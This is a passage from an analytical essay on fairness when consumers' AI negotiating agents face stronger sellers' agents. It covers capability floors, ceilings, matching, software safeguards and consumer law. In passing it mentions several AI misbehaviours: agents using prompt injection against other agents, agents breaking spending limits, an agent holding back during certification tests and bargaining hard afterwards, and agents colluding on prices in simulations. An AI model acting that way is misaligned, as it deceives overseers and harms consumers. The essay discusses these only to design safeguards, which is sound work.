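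The difference in visibility seems more serious to me. A person who sees that the other side has brought an expensive lawyer can hire one too, ask for more time or refuse to negotiate. Leah sees only a chat window, or nothing at all. Clients often misjudge human experts too, but they usually know when they are facing one. If Omar had to disclose which agent he was using, Leah would at least have a reason to check the price elsewhere, as long as she or her agent knew how capable his agent was.

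### What a delegate owes the other side

A delegate's job is to press its own principal's case, and the other party has a representative to do the same. If Omar's agent accepted $60 out of sympathy for Leah, it would be giving away his $10 without asking him. This is the best argument that a delegate owes the other side nothing beyond what the law requires. On this view, exploiting a weaker negotiator is no more wrong than exploiting an opponent's weak defence in chess.

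But chess players agree to compete against opponents who may be better prepared, while Leah only wanted a bicycle. The argument from a division of labour between representatives is also less convincing when one of them is too weak to protect its side. In defending people's right to use agents online, Pattison and colleagues argue that a delegate is a way for its principal to use an entitlement the principal already holds. If so, a delegate cannot have permissions that its principal lacks, and if it would be wrong for Omar to invent a rival buyer, it is also wrong for his agent to do so.

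There is a good case for a duty of honesty, though it needn't require full disclosure. Omar's agent may keep quiet about the $40 he would accept, because nobody expects a seller to reveal it. False claims about the goods or about other buyers are worse, since they change what the other side thinks the deal is worth. Bluffing about one's own limit, as the buyer's agent trained by Liu and colleagues did, is a borderline case. The usual excuse is that experienced human hagglers expect such bluffs and discount them. But a weak agent may take them literally, so the excuse doesn't cover the opponents most likely to be fooled. Prompt injection can't be excused this way against any opponent, because it bypasses the other agent's judgment.

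Exploiting some errors also seems wrong, even when no one lies. In the supply contracts, one buyer's agent offered so much for 40 units that it could break even only by selling them all. A seller that knew the resale price could have seen the mistake. The non-worseness claim doesn't justify exploiting it, because the buyer's expected result was a loss. Even on a strict view of consent, a deal is open to question when an agent exceeds its authority. If a buyer's agent has said that its limit is $500 and then accepts $900, the seller's agent has good reason to doubt that the buyer agreed to that price.

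A modest duty would require a delegate to ask for confirmation before accepting an offer that no informed principal could plausibly want. This takes one message, and the seller loses nothing if the buyer does want the deal. A broader duty to look after the other side's interests would be harder to defend. The delegate would have to guess at values it can't observe, and buyers would have an incentive to fake mistakes or reopen deals they regretted. The broader duty would also conflict with the loyalty people use a delegate for. The modest duty wouldn't cover Leah's $70 bicycle. Her agent accepted a price that a sensible buyer might accept, so Omar's agent has no evident error to point out, and requiring it to correct the price would mean requiring it to bargain less well.

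## Capability floors, ceilings and matching

Leah would still pay $70 if Omar's agent had a duty to point out obvious errors. Changing that price requires changing how capable the agents are or which agents deal with each other. A government could guarantee Leah a better agent (a *capability floor*), put a ceiling on the capability of the agents that sellers use, or set up a system in which her agent deals only with agents of similar ability.

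### A guaranteed agent for everyone

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who leads policy work at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, imagines personal agents that settle disputes people now leave to regulators. For example, a delivery truck's agent would either pay residents who object to diesel fumes or take another route. Since people without a good agent would do badly, he suggests that governments or philanthropies provide baseline agent services, much as public defenders represent people who can't pay for a lawyer. He also suggests a model based on Sweden's school vouchers, in which the state would give people credits to use with an agent supplier they choose.

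Krier would give people generous computing credits for healthcare choices, educational planning and democratic decisions, but none for disputes over garage parking or lawn ornaments. Haggling over a bicycle seems closer to a parking dispute, so these targeted credits probably wouldn't help Leah. His alternative, a basic allowance of credits that people spend as they like, would help her, and officials would not have to decide which negotiations are essential. He thinks a mixture of the two might work best.

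He expects the cost of agents to approach zero as they become a commodity, and notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. The phone comparison works for tasks like filling in a form, where last year's agent is still good enough, but a negotiating agent's value depends on how capable its opponent is. Keeping up with the sellers who have the best agents can therefore stay expensive even if a fixed level of capability becomes almost free.

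*Universal basic agency*, an idea that Sharp and colleagues call promising, would entitle everyone to an effective agent, even if other people had stronger agents or more of them. It justifies this floor by treating access to agents as a *primary good*, Rawls's term for things that citizens need whatever they want from life. Rawls required basic liberties to be equal but allowed unequal income and wealth if the inequality benefits the worst off, so calling agents a primary good doesn't settle how large a gap is acceptable. The idea may also be inconsistent when applied to bargaining, because other people's stronger agents can make a basic agent ineffective.

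### How to specify and test a floor

Sharp and colleagues do not specify the required quality, but they suggest measuring how agents from different tiers perform in controlled strategic interactions. For negotiation, a regulator could test each candidate agent in many simulated deals against strong opponents and set several limits on the results, since no single limit would be enough.

| Requirement | What it prevents | How a bad agent could still pass |
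|---|---|---|
| Few loss-making deals | Accepting offers worse than no deal | Refuse almost everything |
| Many agreements when both sides could gain | Missing good deals | Accept almost any price |
| Small expected shortfall | Poor results on average | Hide rare, large losses among many good deals |

The *expected shortfall* compares the candidate with a reference agent that faces the same opponents:

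shortfall = 1 − (candidate's average gain / reference agent's average gain).

Failed talks count as zero and loss-making deals as negative. In the supply contracts that Liang and Xu studied, GPT-5-mini has a shortfall of about 7% as a buyer and 27% as a seller when the opponent and the reference agent are both GPT-5.2. If the limit were 10%, it would pass as a buyer and fail as a seller, so a regulator would have to certify each role separately, and probably each kind of purchase.

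Checking that an agent meets the limit on loss-making deals takes many tests. To be 95% confident that an agent's true rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 independent deals without a loss. For a limit of 0.1%, the number rises to 2,995. Each flagship in the main self-play test completed 240 negotiations without a loss, which shows only that its rate in that setting is probably below about 1.2%. A test that allows no losses would also reject many agents that meet the limit. For example, an agent that loses money in 0.5% of its deals would fail the 299-deal test almost four times in five. A larger test that allows a few losses would reject such agents less often.

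Running this many negotiations is still affordable. If each side's tokens cost 72 cents per negotiation, the price of the most expensive model in the earlier illustration, 3,000 negotiations would cost about $4,300. Designing realistic cases would probably cost more. The tester would also have to keep the opponents secret and change them regularly, because suppliers could otherwise train their agents to beat those opponents.

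Tests for a capability floor also have to vary market conditions. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) tested agents under several conditions and found that buyers' agents did consistently worse against a monopolist, whichever model they used. An agent that passes in a competitive market may therefore get poor terms from a monopolist, and a capability floor can't give the buyer another seller to turn to.

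### Preventing blunders or limiting the gap

An *absolute floor* requires an agent to meet a fixed standard, such as almost never accepting a loss. A *relative floor* limits how far an agent may fall behind the best agents. Suppose a basic agent gains $90 per deal against this year's sellers, while the best agent gains $100. Next year, against tougher sellers, the basic agent gains $85 and a new best agent gains $110. If the basic agent still almost never accepts a loss, it meets the absolute floor in both years. But its shortfall against the best agent has grown from 10% to 23%, so a relative floor with a 10% limit would require an upgrade.

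A relative floor would need frequent resets. In 2026, subscribers received another new model soon after free users got GPT-6, so a regulator that tested once a year would often compare agents with an outdated reference.

The evidence for an absolute floor is much stronger. In the supply contracts, 19.2% of baseline models' deals lost money, compared with only 0.6% of mid-tier models' deals, so guaranteeing everyone mid-tier performance would have prevented nearly all of these mistakes without giving everyone a flagship model. Liang and Xu conclude that firms using models below this level need an automated check that each deal is profitable.

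These figures come from self-play, so they don't show how often a baseline agent would accept a loss against a flagship. A floor test therefore has to use strong opponents. Cheap current models may already pass such a test. If they do, an absolute floor would mostly have to ensure that users have access to an agent that can act for them, which free plans don't always include.

A regulator should also set the floor by a model's results, not by its place in its supplier's range. Google's and OpenAI's baseline models would have the same label, but Google's achieved 98.7% of the possible surplus, about as much as the flagships, while OpenAI's achieved 84.6%.

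A relative floor depends on the less reliable assumption that narrowing the gap in capability narrows the gap in outcomes. This was often true among models from the same supplier, but bargaining style could matter more between suppliers. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* found no consistently strong link between a model's size and its negotiating score, except within Google's Gemini series. A relative floor would therefore have to limit how far the weaker model falls behind in actual negotiations, rather than on a general benchmark.

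Giving both sides equally capable agents may not restore the price buyers got before the seller upgraded. In matches between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, a buyer who made the same upgrade as the seller recovered less than half of the loss. This is only one pair of models, but it is a reason not to promise that equal access would bring a full recovery.

### A public agent or subsidised private ones

A government that wants a capability floor can build an agent or pay for people to use private ones. Sharp and colleagues don't choose between these options, but they note that governments have a mixed record in running digital services and that a guarantee through one provider could create lock-in and weaken competition.

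The cost of a subsidy depends heavily on its form. Suppose 10 million households each negotiate 20 times a year. Token credits at 72 cents per negotiation would cost $144 million a year. A $20 monthly subscription for each household would cost $2.4 billion, nearly 17 times as much, though it would also cover many other uses. Neither figure includes testing, support or compensation for mistakes.

A public agent has the advantage of not having to serve a shop or an advertiser. But if millions of people used the same one, every large seller could practise against the same opponent. That would make it an unusually valuable target for the kind of training that Liu and colleagues gave their buyer's agent.

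Vouchers spread people across several suppliers. Krier expects competition to provide much of the remaining protection, because users will abandon agents that serve them badly. In bargaining, this is doubtful unless users get help judging their agents, since a household might need 20 years of purchases to detect a 2% disadvantage. A voucher scheme would therefore have to publish each agent's test results, and could refuse to pay for agents that fail.

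Users can also become locked in to private suppliers, because an agent that has learned a person's preferences over several years is hard to replace. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) proposes that governments apply data-portability rules to agents from the start, so that users can take this information with them.

Kapoor and colleagues also describe a middle course in which governments fund capable models with public weights, along with affordable computing power, and small companies build the agents. Public weights matter because a company that rents access to a closed model depends on its owner's strategy, and an owner that runs a shopping platform may not welcome agents that take business away from it. Kapoor and colleagues doubted that good agents would run on people's own devices any time soon, so public weights would not be enough without the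 computing power to run them.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes equalising budgets instead of agents. Each user would receive the same amount of a virtual currency, and their agents would bid with it for shared resources such as computing time and data. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that a division is fair if nobody would prefer someone else's bundle to their own. The paper concedes that a more capable agent may still bid more cleverly. The scheme also covers only resources that the auction controls, so it would not apply to Leah's bicycle, which she would still buy with her own money.

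These measures need not slow innovation much. Vouchers add paying customers, and a supplier that meets the floor can still sell something better. The risk is greater if a government takes computing power from other projects to provide the floor. Sharp and colleagues warn that this could sacrifice work of substantial benefit to society.

A floor could also become the standard for the poor. If only low-income households used the public agent, a seller that recognised it would learn something about the customer's income and know which tactics work. Voters with private agents would have little reason to demand improvements. Universal basic agency would be open to this objection even if it worked as planned, because it lets people who can pay use better agents. Offering everyone the same agent and letting consumers conceal which agent they use would reduce the problem. Resetting the floor regularly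 would also help, because an absolute floor that prevents blunders may not prevent second-class service.

Platforms can make any capability floor useless by refusing to admit users' agents. Kapoor and colleagues want competition regulators to stop platforms from doing this. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of an AI AGENT Act in June 2026. Pattison and colleagues describe the draft as very close to their own work on access. They doubt that existing competition law would be enough, because the Supreme Court has held that companies generally have no duty to help their rivals.

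### Ceilings on traders' agents

A government could weaken the trader's agent instead of strengthening the consumer's. Sharp and colleagues mention caps on agents' power, mainly to warn that they could constrain innovation. A cap designed to protect consumers might forbid shops from using models above a certain benchmark score to negotiate with households. The state would not have to supply agents to anyone, and if the rule worked, it would benefit even people who had never heard of it.

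The main difficulty is that a benchmark score doesn't show which agent takes more from consumers. Suppose a shop uses Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's flagship, and the ceiling forces it to switch to the less capable GPT-5-mini. In the supply contracts, a buyer with GPT-5.2 got 66% of the surplus against Qwen3-Max and 52% against GPT-5-mini, so the switch would have reduced the buyer's share.

A shop could also obey the ceiling and keep most of its advantage by having a powerful model plan its opening prices and concessions, then giving the plan to a permitted model. Or it could train a small model to bargain, as Liu and colleagues did with a buyer's agent that outperformed GPT-5.4. An inspector would have to examine the shop's prompts, training and planning software as well as which model it uses.

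Weaker sellers waste some of the gain from trade, too. When the buyer had GPT-5-mini, limiting the seller to the same model instead of GPT-5.2 would have raised the buyer's profit by $93 and cut the seller's by $154, a loss of $1.66 for each dollar the buyer gained. The waste could be smaller in a sale where only the price is negotiable, but a weaker agent may still fail to close good deals. If the ceiling were low enough, shops would also have to use agents that sometimes sell at a loss, and they might raise their listed prices to cover it.

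Sharp and colleagues also ask whether to limit how many agents one actor can run. Limiting a shop's agents would have little effect on price, because each customer negotiates with one copy at a time. Customers would mostly notice a longer wait.

A limit on outcomes avoids the problem of measuring capability. A regulator could send strong and weak test agents to buy the same product from the same shop, and penalise the shop if the average prices differed by more than, say, 2%. The shop could use any model. But it might comply by charging everyone $1,000 for a laptop instead of $980 to customers with strong agents and $1,020 to the rest. The shop's average price would stay the same, and weak negotiators would gain at the expense of strong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on the standard of fairness.

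### Matching agents of similar capability

Matching restricts which agents deal with each other, without changing the agents themselves. Kapoor and colleagues propose credentials that state an agent's core capabilities. They also propose clearinghouses, which are independent services that would check transactions between agents for fraud and manipulation. As an example, they say a user could then tell an agent to trade only with agents of the same capability level, which might reduce the risk of an arms race.

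In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest a slightly different rule, under which an agent would deal only with agents no stronger than itself. A user might want this because stronger agents may be better at prompt injection. They don't discuss price. Pattison and colleagues mention both proposals as possible remedies for inequality.

If everyone adopted Chan and colleagues' rule, only exactly equal agents could trade. If Leah's and Omar's agents differed in capability, the weaker one would refuse the stronger. A practical system would therefore need capability bands wide enough to hold many agents, which would leave some inequality within each band.

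Matching could help weak agents considerably when they can find each other. The table considers two contracts between a weak and a strong buyer and a weak and a strong seller, using the average profits from the supply contracts.

| Arrangement | Gain of the two GPT-5-mini users | Gain of the two GPT-5.2 users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each weak agent meets a strong one | $1,242 | $1,755 | $2,997 |
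| Agents meet their equals | $1,432 | $1,533 | $2,965 |

Matching raises the weaker side's combined gain by $190 and lowers the total by only about 1%, which is small enough to be noise. On these figures, matching helps weak negotiators while reducing the total much less than a ceiling does, provided that equal partners exist.

Matching may cost consumers more than having a weaker agent does. Suppose 20 shops sell the laptop Leah wants, and the best prices they would offer her are spread evenly between $900 and $1,100. On average, the lowest of 20 such prices is about $910. If matching limits her to the two shops whose agents are in her capability band, the lowest price averages about $967. If she can deal with all 20 shops but her weaker agent makes her pay 2% more, she pays about $928 on average, which is $39 less than under matching.

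Shops can run several agents at once, so they might respond by using a weaker one for customers in the lower band. Leah would then regain her choice of sellers, and matching would work like a voluntary ceiling. It would also have a ceiling's weaknesses, because a shop could train the weaker agent to bargain or give it a detailed plan. A shop with plenty of other customers might not offer a weaker agent at all, and the people with the weakest agents would then lose access to that shop.

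Equal capability doesn't guarantee a good or equal division either. When negotiating against copies of themselves, baseline models still agreed to many loss-making deals, and Qwen3-Max still left most of the surplus with the buyer. Matching therefore also needs an absolute capability floor, and credentials would have to describe bargaining results as well as general ability. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* found that most models closed more deals with opponents from their own series, so two agents with equal scores but different makers might reach agreement less often than two from the same maker.

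The credentials may also be untrustworthy. Tomašev and colleagues describe *verifiable credentials*, digital certificates with a cryptographic signature that reveals tampering. The signature shows who issued a certificate, but not whether the issuer tested anything. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study they cite found the certified sites significantly less trustworthy than the rest. Chan and colleagues add that a capability certificate would have to account for later training. This would probably require analysing a record of the agent's behaviour, and they say nobody has worked out how to do that while preserving privacy. Protocols also need common standards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists developing them among the key challenges for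 AI agents.

Under matching, unlike with most certification, a shop that wanted access to customers with weak agents would benefit from a poor test result. It could submit an agent that holds back during the test and bargains hard afterwards. Testers would have to keep checking results in real sales, and the clearinghouse would be in the best position to do so.

A credential that Leah's agent shows to every shop would also identify her as an easy customer. The clearinghouse could avoid this by checking both certificates itself and telling each side only whether the other is in its band. But a shop whose own agent is certified in the lowest band would still know that every customer it is matched with has a weak agent too.

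## Protected defaults for consumers, in software and in law

A *protected default* limits how much a consumer can lose when her agent is weaker than the other side's, without narrowing the gap between the agents. It applies automatically unless she deliberately and validly changes it. A bank's daily withdrawal limit, for example, covers customers who have never heard of it, and a customer who needs more cash can raise it. Automatic coverage matters because people with weak agents may also be the least likely to adjust their agents' settings.

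These safeguards can be part of the agent's software, the rules of a marketplace, or the law.

### Limits on the consumer's agent

Suppose Leah wants a laptop that one shop lists at $1,000 and others usually sell for $960. It is worth $1,050 to her, and she has $1,200 in her account. The shop's AI agent negotiates much better than hers. The table adds five safeguards one at a time. The figures are invented, but Zhu and colleagues found the same kinds of mistake in their consumer simulation.

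| Safeguard added | What happens | Price |
|---|---|---|
| None | Her agent reveals the $1,200 and accepts an offer below it | $1,150 |
| Spending limit of $1,050 | Software blocks higher prices, but her agent reveals the new limit | $1,045 |
| No disclosure of the limit | The shop offers the listed price, and her agent accepts because it is within the limit | $1,000 |
| Reference-price check | Software blocks any price more than 3% above the usual $960 | $985 |
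| Stopping rule | Her agent stops haggling once the shop has repeated its price three times | $985 |
| Approval above $500 | Leah sees the offer next to the usual price and accepts | $985 |

A strong agent would have paid $930. The safeguards therefore save Leah $165 of the $220 that her weak agent would have cost her. She still pays the other $55, even though every safeguard works as intended, because they allow a price of $985.

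Liu and colleagues' training experiment provides some evidence of this limitation. Software kept the seller from selling below cost, but the trained buyer still took most of the surplus.

An ordinary program should enforce the agent's spending limit, because even strong models sometimes break limits in their instructions. The program has to check the total price, including delivery and fees, before the agent sends its acceptance. Blocking only the payment may be too late, because the agent could already have agreed to a binding contract. It should also add up related purchases, or the agent could get around the limit by buying a laptop and its charger in separate deals.

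The safest way to keep the budget secret is not to tell the model. The program can hold the $1,050 limit and give the agent a target of $930. The agent then can't reveal the limit, even if the shop uses prompt injection. But the shop could still discover the limit by starting high and lowering its price until the agent accepts. The agent therefore also needs a rule against taking the first offer that passes the checks.

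A spending limit can also help a buyer when the seller knows about it. If the shop believes that Leah's agent cannot pay more than $940, it has to choose between $940 and no sale. In the consumer simulation, agents with smaller budgets won larger discounts. Leah's agent could therefore hide the $1,050 and announce a lower limit for this negotiation, which would be true if the software enforced it. However, the shop might refuse, and Leah would lose a purchase she wanted.

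The shop's own listed price is a poor reference price because the shop can raise it. Prices from recent sales by several other shops are better, though they are hard to find for used or unusual goods. Leah paid Omar $70 for her bicycle. If the usual price was $60, a check with a 3% margin would have blocked the purchase because the limit would have been $61.80. But nobody else was selling a bicycle that week, so the check might have left her without one.

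The check can also weaken over time if many agents rely on it. Suppose they all pay 3% above the usual price, and those sales then determine the next usual price. After five rounds, the usual price has risen by 16%. Competition between shops would normally slow this, as would basing the usual price on the cheaper offers available instead of the average sale.

A stopping rule prevents deadlocks with a seller that has already reached its lowest price. When the talks end, the agent accepts the last offer if it passes the other checks and leaves if it doesn't. A shop that knows the exact rule could end the talks early by repeating its price three times straight away, so the number of repeats that triggers the rule should vary.

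*Human approval.* *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four UK regulators, recommends clear thresholds for when an agent must ask for approval. It also warns of consent fatigue, in which people tire of reading requests and approve them automatically. A high threshold means fewer requests but lets more overpayment through. If Leah also makes 19 purchases of $300 each and her agent pays 2% too much on each, she loses $114 a year without being asked to approve any of them.

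Approval is also of little use without a comparison. If the message gives only the price of $985, Leah can't tell whether it is a good one. If it also gave the usual price of $960, she might look elsewhere, but she still wouldn't know that a better agent could have paid $930.

### Changing the format of the sale

A marketplace can also make bargaining skill less important. If a shop posts a fixed price, Leah's agent only has to compare that price with her limit and with other shops' prices. However, fixed formats prevent some deals that would benefit both sides.

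A simple model shows how large this cost can be. Suppose the most a buyer would pay and the least a seller would accept are each equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100, and each side knows only its own figure. The buyer's figure is higher in half of all meetings, and a deal in those meetings is worth an average of $33.33 to the two sides combined. If they made every such deal, they would gain an average of $16.67 per meeting.

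| Format | Average total gain per meeting | Share of the maximum | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile deal completed | $16.67 | 100% | Depends on the bargaining |
| Marketplace fixes the price at $50 | $12.50 | 75% | $6.25 |
| Seller posts the price | $12.50 | 75% | $4.17 |
| Sealed bids, with the difference split | $14.06 | 84% | $7.03 |

At a fixed price of $50, a deal happens only if the buyer's limit is above $50 and the seller's is below it. This is true in a quarter of meetings, and the average gain from those deals is $50. A buyer who would pay $45 can't trade with a seller who would accept $20, although both could gain.

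When the seller posts the price, its best price is halfway between its own minimum and $100. A seller who would accept $40 posts $70, so a buyer who would pay at most $60 doesn't buy. The total gain is the same as with the marketplace's price, but the seller gets two-thirds of it. Posted prices therefore protect Leah from the shop's haggling, but a shop with little competition can still set a high price.

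With sealed bids, each side submits one price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's. The buyer has a reason to bid below its limit, and the seller has a reason to ask for more than its minimum. In the standard equilibrium, a buyer with limit *v* bids (2/3)*v* + $8.33, and a seller with minimum *c* asks for (2/3)*c* + $25. They trade only if *v* is at least $25 more than *c*, so deals with smaller gains fail. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under these conditions, no voluntary format can complete every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. A neutral mediator who asks both agents for their limits in private faces the same problem, because each agent has a reason to misstate its limit.

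Sealed bids also give skilled bidders some advantage. Suppose Leah would pay up to $80 for a lamp and the seller would accept as little as $40. If both bid according to the formulas, the price is $56.67. If Leah's agent naively bids the full $80 and the seller still follows the formula, she pays $65.83.

A different auction removes this problem when several shops sell the same thing. Each shop submits a sealed price, and the cheapest shop makes the sale at the second-lowest price. A shop can't gain by asking for more than its true minimum, because its bid affects only whether it wins. Leah's agent doesn't have to bargain. But the auction fails if the shops coordinate. The DRCF describes experiments in which language-model agents reached unusually high prices in pricing and bidding simulations without being told to collude.

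Letting the agents haggle without conversation seems less useful. In the supply contracts, removing conversation slightly reduced efficiency and did not weaken Qwen3-Max's advantage as a buyer. Fixed formats also work best when price is the only term. If a form has no field for the delivery date, Leah can't accept a later delivery in return for a lower price.

### Mediating the choice of agents

Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, propose intervening before the negotiation, when people choose their agents. They treat this choice as a game, because the best model for one side depends on which model the other side chooses. A platform could restrict the choice of models, reward certain choices, or recommend a combination of models.

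A test of the idea used existing data on 13 models that bargained by alternating offers, with each model's results averaged over many kinds of market. If both people choose freely, the only stable outcome is that the person who makes the first offer uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their combined gain is about 0.073 on the dataset's scale, of which the first mover gets 0.047.

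If a platform restricts both people to Google's Gemini models, excluding the outdated Gemini 1.5 Flash, their combined gain rises by 11.26%. But leaving that one model on the list could do harm, because it creates another stable outcome in which both people choose it and do worse than with no restriction.

Vouchers work better in this data. The platform recommends a pair of models and gives the two people discounts if both follow it. This raises the combined gain by 29.6%. The expected cost of the vouchers is about 10% of the original combined gain, or roughly a third of the improvement.

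These results are about efficiency and don't show that the weaker side is protected, because a rise in the combined gain could go entirely to the person who was already doing better. Madmon and Tennenholtz note that a mediator could aim for equal gains instead, but they maximise the total in their calculations for the bargaining data. The models are also old, and a real platform may have its own reasons for recommending one supplier.

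One of their invented examples shows how the two aims can conflict. In a contract negotiation, one side can pay for a tool that looks up market prices and strengthens its bargaining position. Banning the tool raises the combined gain from 7.80 to 8.47, but the side that loses it gets 3.85 instead of 3.90. A reference-price check for Leah is a tool of this kind. A platform might ban it if it wanted only the largest combined gain, or provide it for free to protect consumers.

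In another example, two sides choose a format for their negotiation. One has a powerful model and prefers free-form language. The other has a more limited open model, pays more to process language, and prefers structured messages. Free-form language gives the first side 5 points and the second 3, structured messages reverse those payoffs, and each side loses 2 points if they choose different formats. The total is 8 in either format, so the choice between them affects only who gets more.

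Without coordination, both sides may choose a format at random in a way that reduces their expected total to less than 2. A platform can prevent this by promising either side a bonus of 8 points if it alone uses the recommended format. Each side then does best by using that format whatever the other does, so both use it and the platform never has to award the bonus. Madmon and Tennenholtz use the promise to get both sides to use free-form language. The same promise would work for structured messages, so a marketplace could make the format that suits the weaker agent its default without reducing the total.

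Intervention can discourage experimentation, and someone who loses an advantage may regard the change as unfair. Intervention also needs a platform with enough control over the models. A marketplace that supplies the models or charges for their use can restrict or subsidise them, but nobody has that power when two independent agents negotiate over the open internet.

### When an agent's bad deal binds its user

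Contract law gives Leah little protection if her agent simply bargains badly. The federal E-Sign Act and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, allow software to form a contract. Under the uniform act, two electronic agents can form one even if no person knew about or reviewed the terms.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 as a template for national legislation. It also treats automated contracts as valid, but if a system does something its user could not reasonably have expected, the other side can't rely on that action if it knew, or should have known, that the action was unexpected. This could help a buyer whose agent announces a $500 limit and then accepts $900. It would not help with the $985 laptop, because buyers can reasonably expect an agent to pay a price like that.

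The European Law Institute, which drafts proposals for legal reform, published principles and model rules for consumers' digital assistants in 2025. The rules attribute an assistant's actions to the consumer who uses it but preserve her ordinary consumer rights. Leah would therefore keep any right to cancel an online purchase, and could use it if she discovered in time that she could have paid less.

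### Why a worse price is seldom unlawful

Consumer law in Europe lets courts strike out unfair terms in standard contracts, but they usually can't review the price. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms, a court doesn't review whether the price is adequate for the goods if the contract states it in plain, intelligible language. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has a similar exclusion for prices that are transparent and prominent. A court can therefore review a hidden cancellation fee, but not whether a clearly stated price of $985 was too much for a laptop.

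There are good reasons for this. Judges don't know what goods should cost, and sellers couldn't rely on their contracts if customers could reopen every deal over the price. Legislators also assume that consumers check prices and go elsewhere if they are too high. AI agents make that assumption less reliable, because the consumer may see the price only after her agent has agreed to it.

US courts can refuse to enforce a contract that is extremely unfair, or *unconscionable*. They usually look for both very one-sided terms and a problem in how the parties made the deal, such as the lack of a meaningful choice. In *Jones v. Star Credit Corp.* (1969), a New York court applied this rule to a couple on welfare who had agreed to pay $900, before credit charges, for a freezer worth about $300. Leah paid 17% more than usual for her bicycle and about 3% more for her laptop, so a court would be very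 unlikely to help her with either.

Deception can be unlawful even if the resulting price is ordinary, as when a shop's agent invents another buyer to hurry Leah's agent. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against *unfair* practices, but it must show that they cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. Small losses to many people can count as substantial. Deliberately identifying customers with weak agents and charging them more might meet this test, but a shop that only used a better agent would have a strong defence. It could argue that customers were free to compare prices and that its agent also gave some of them discounts.

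Disclosure rules for personalised prices could make such practices easier to notice. A New York law from 2025 requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. It is less clear whether the law would require a notice if the shop's agent adjusted its price only in response to how Leah's agent bargained, without using information about Leah herself.

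### What UK regulators expect

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's main consumer protection authority, published two documents on AI agents on 9 March 2026. One of them, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, is guidance that says businesses are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. A business that breaks consumer law could have to pay a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and compensate its customers.

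*CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), an article by the law firm RPC, notes that the guidance isn't legally binding, but the consumer law it explains is. A shop therefore can't excuse its agent's lie about a rival buyer by blaming the company that built the model. The guidance also tells businesses to test their agents, have people check them regularly, and correct problems quickly, especially if an agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers.

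The CMA's research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) warns that a consumer's agent may not be a "faithful servant", because its provider could design it to steer people towards more profitable products. One of its examples is an agent that monitors prices, negotiates offers and switches suppliers for its user. The CMA recommends mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions, detailed logs, and clear liability if the agent exceeds its instructions.

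Neither document discusses what happens when a consumer's agent faces a better one and, though honest and working properly, gets worse prices than its opponent would get in its place. Even for the agent that negotiates, the risks the CMA lists are poor information about the agent's limitations, mistaken decisions and hidden incentives. The DRCF's foresight paper, published on 31 March, is not a statement of policy, and its section on digital inequality concerns devices, internet access and people's ability to understand AI.

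The Consumer Rights Act, which the DRCF mentions, might apply to negotiating agents. It requires services and digital content to meet minimum standards of quality and fitness for purpose. A company that sells a negotiating agent could breach these standards if the agent regularly ignored its spending limit. Proving a breach would be much harder if the agent paid 2% more than the best agent would have, since a product can be satisfactory without being the best available. The Act's rules on digital content generally apply only if the consumer has paid, so they may not help someone using a free agent.

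The other rule is the Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to deliver good outcomes for consumers and avoid foreseeable harm. If a firm's agent consistently gave worse terms to people with weak agents, the firm would have to consider how those customers fared, not just whether its agent told the truth. But the duty covers only regulated financial services, so it might apply to the purchase of an insurance policy but not to the purchase of a laptop.

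### The EU's proposed rules for buying agents

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a set of new rules on digital markets, including rules for software that makes contracts for consumers. In the explanatory memorandum, the Commission says that existing law on unfair commercial practices predates the spread of personalisation and other digital methods of influencing consumers. As of December, the Act is still a proposal, and Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) notes that there is no timetable for the legislative process. Once the European Parliament and the Council agree on a text, the rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force.

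The most relevant provision is Article 26, which William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes in detail. When a consumer first uses a buying agent, she must choose between three settings:

- confirming every contract the agent proposes
- confirming only certain contracts, using criteria such as a maximum price
- allowing the agent to buy without confirmation

The consumer can change her choice at any time. Article 26 applies to independent agents and to assistants that retailers run, but not to financial services.

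This gives consumers control, but it isn't quite a protected default. A consumer who quickly chooses full autonomy has no approval step for ordinary purchases, and the people who understand the risk least may be the most likely to choose it. A stronger rule could have everyone start with a setting that asks them to confirm purchases above a modest price, and let them change it later. How the provider presents the options also affects what consumers choose, although Article 10 of the proposal would ban manipulative interfaces.

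A maximum price has the same weakness as the spending limit in the laptop example. If Leah requires confirmation only above $1,050, her agent can pay $985 without asking. Providers could offer a better rule, such as requiring confirmation for any price more than 2% above the usual one. The $985 price is 2.6% above the usual price, so Leah would have to approve the purchase.

One safeguard would apply whatever the consumer chose. If an agent's provider receives a payment for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent must disclose it and ask for confirmation. Leah would then know that the shop was paying the company behind her agent, but not whether the payment had affected the price. Free agents are more likely to depend on commissions, so their users might also get many of these requests and become more likely to approve them automatically.

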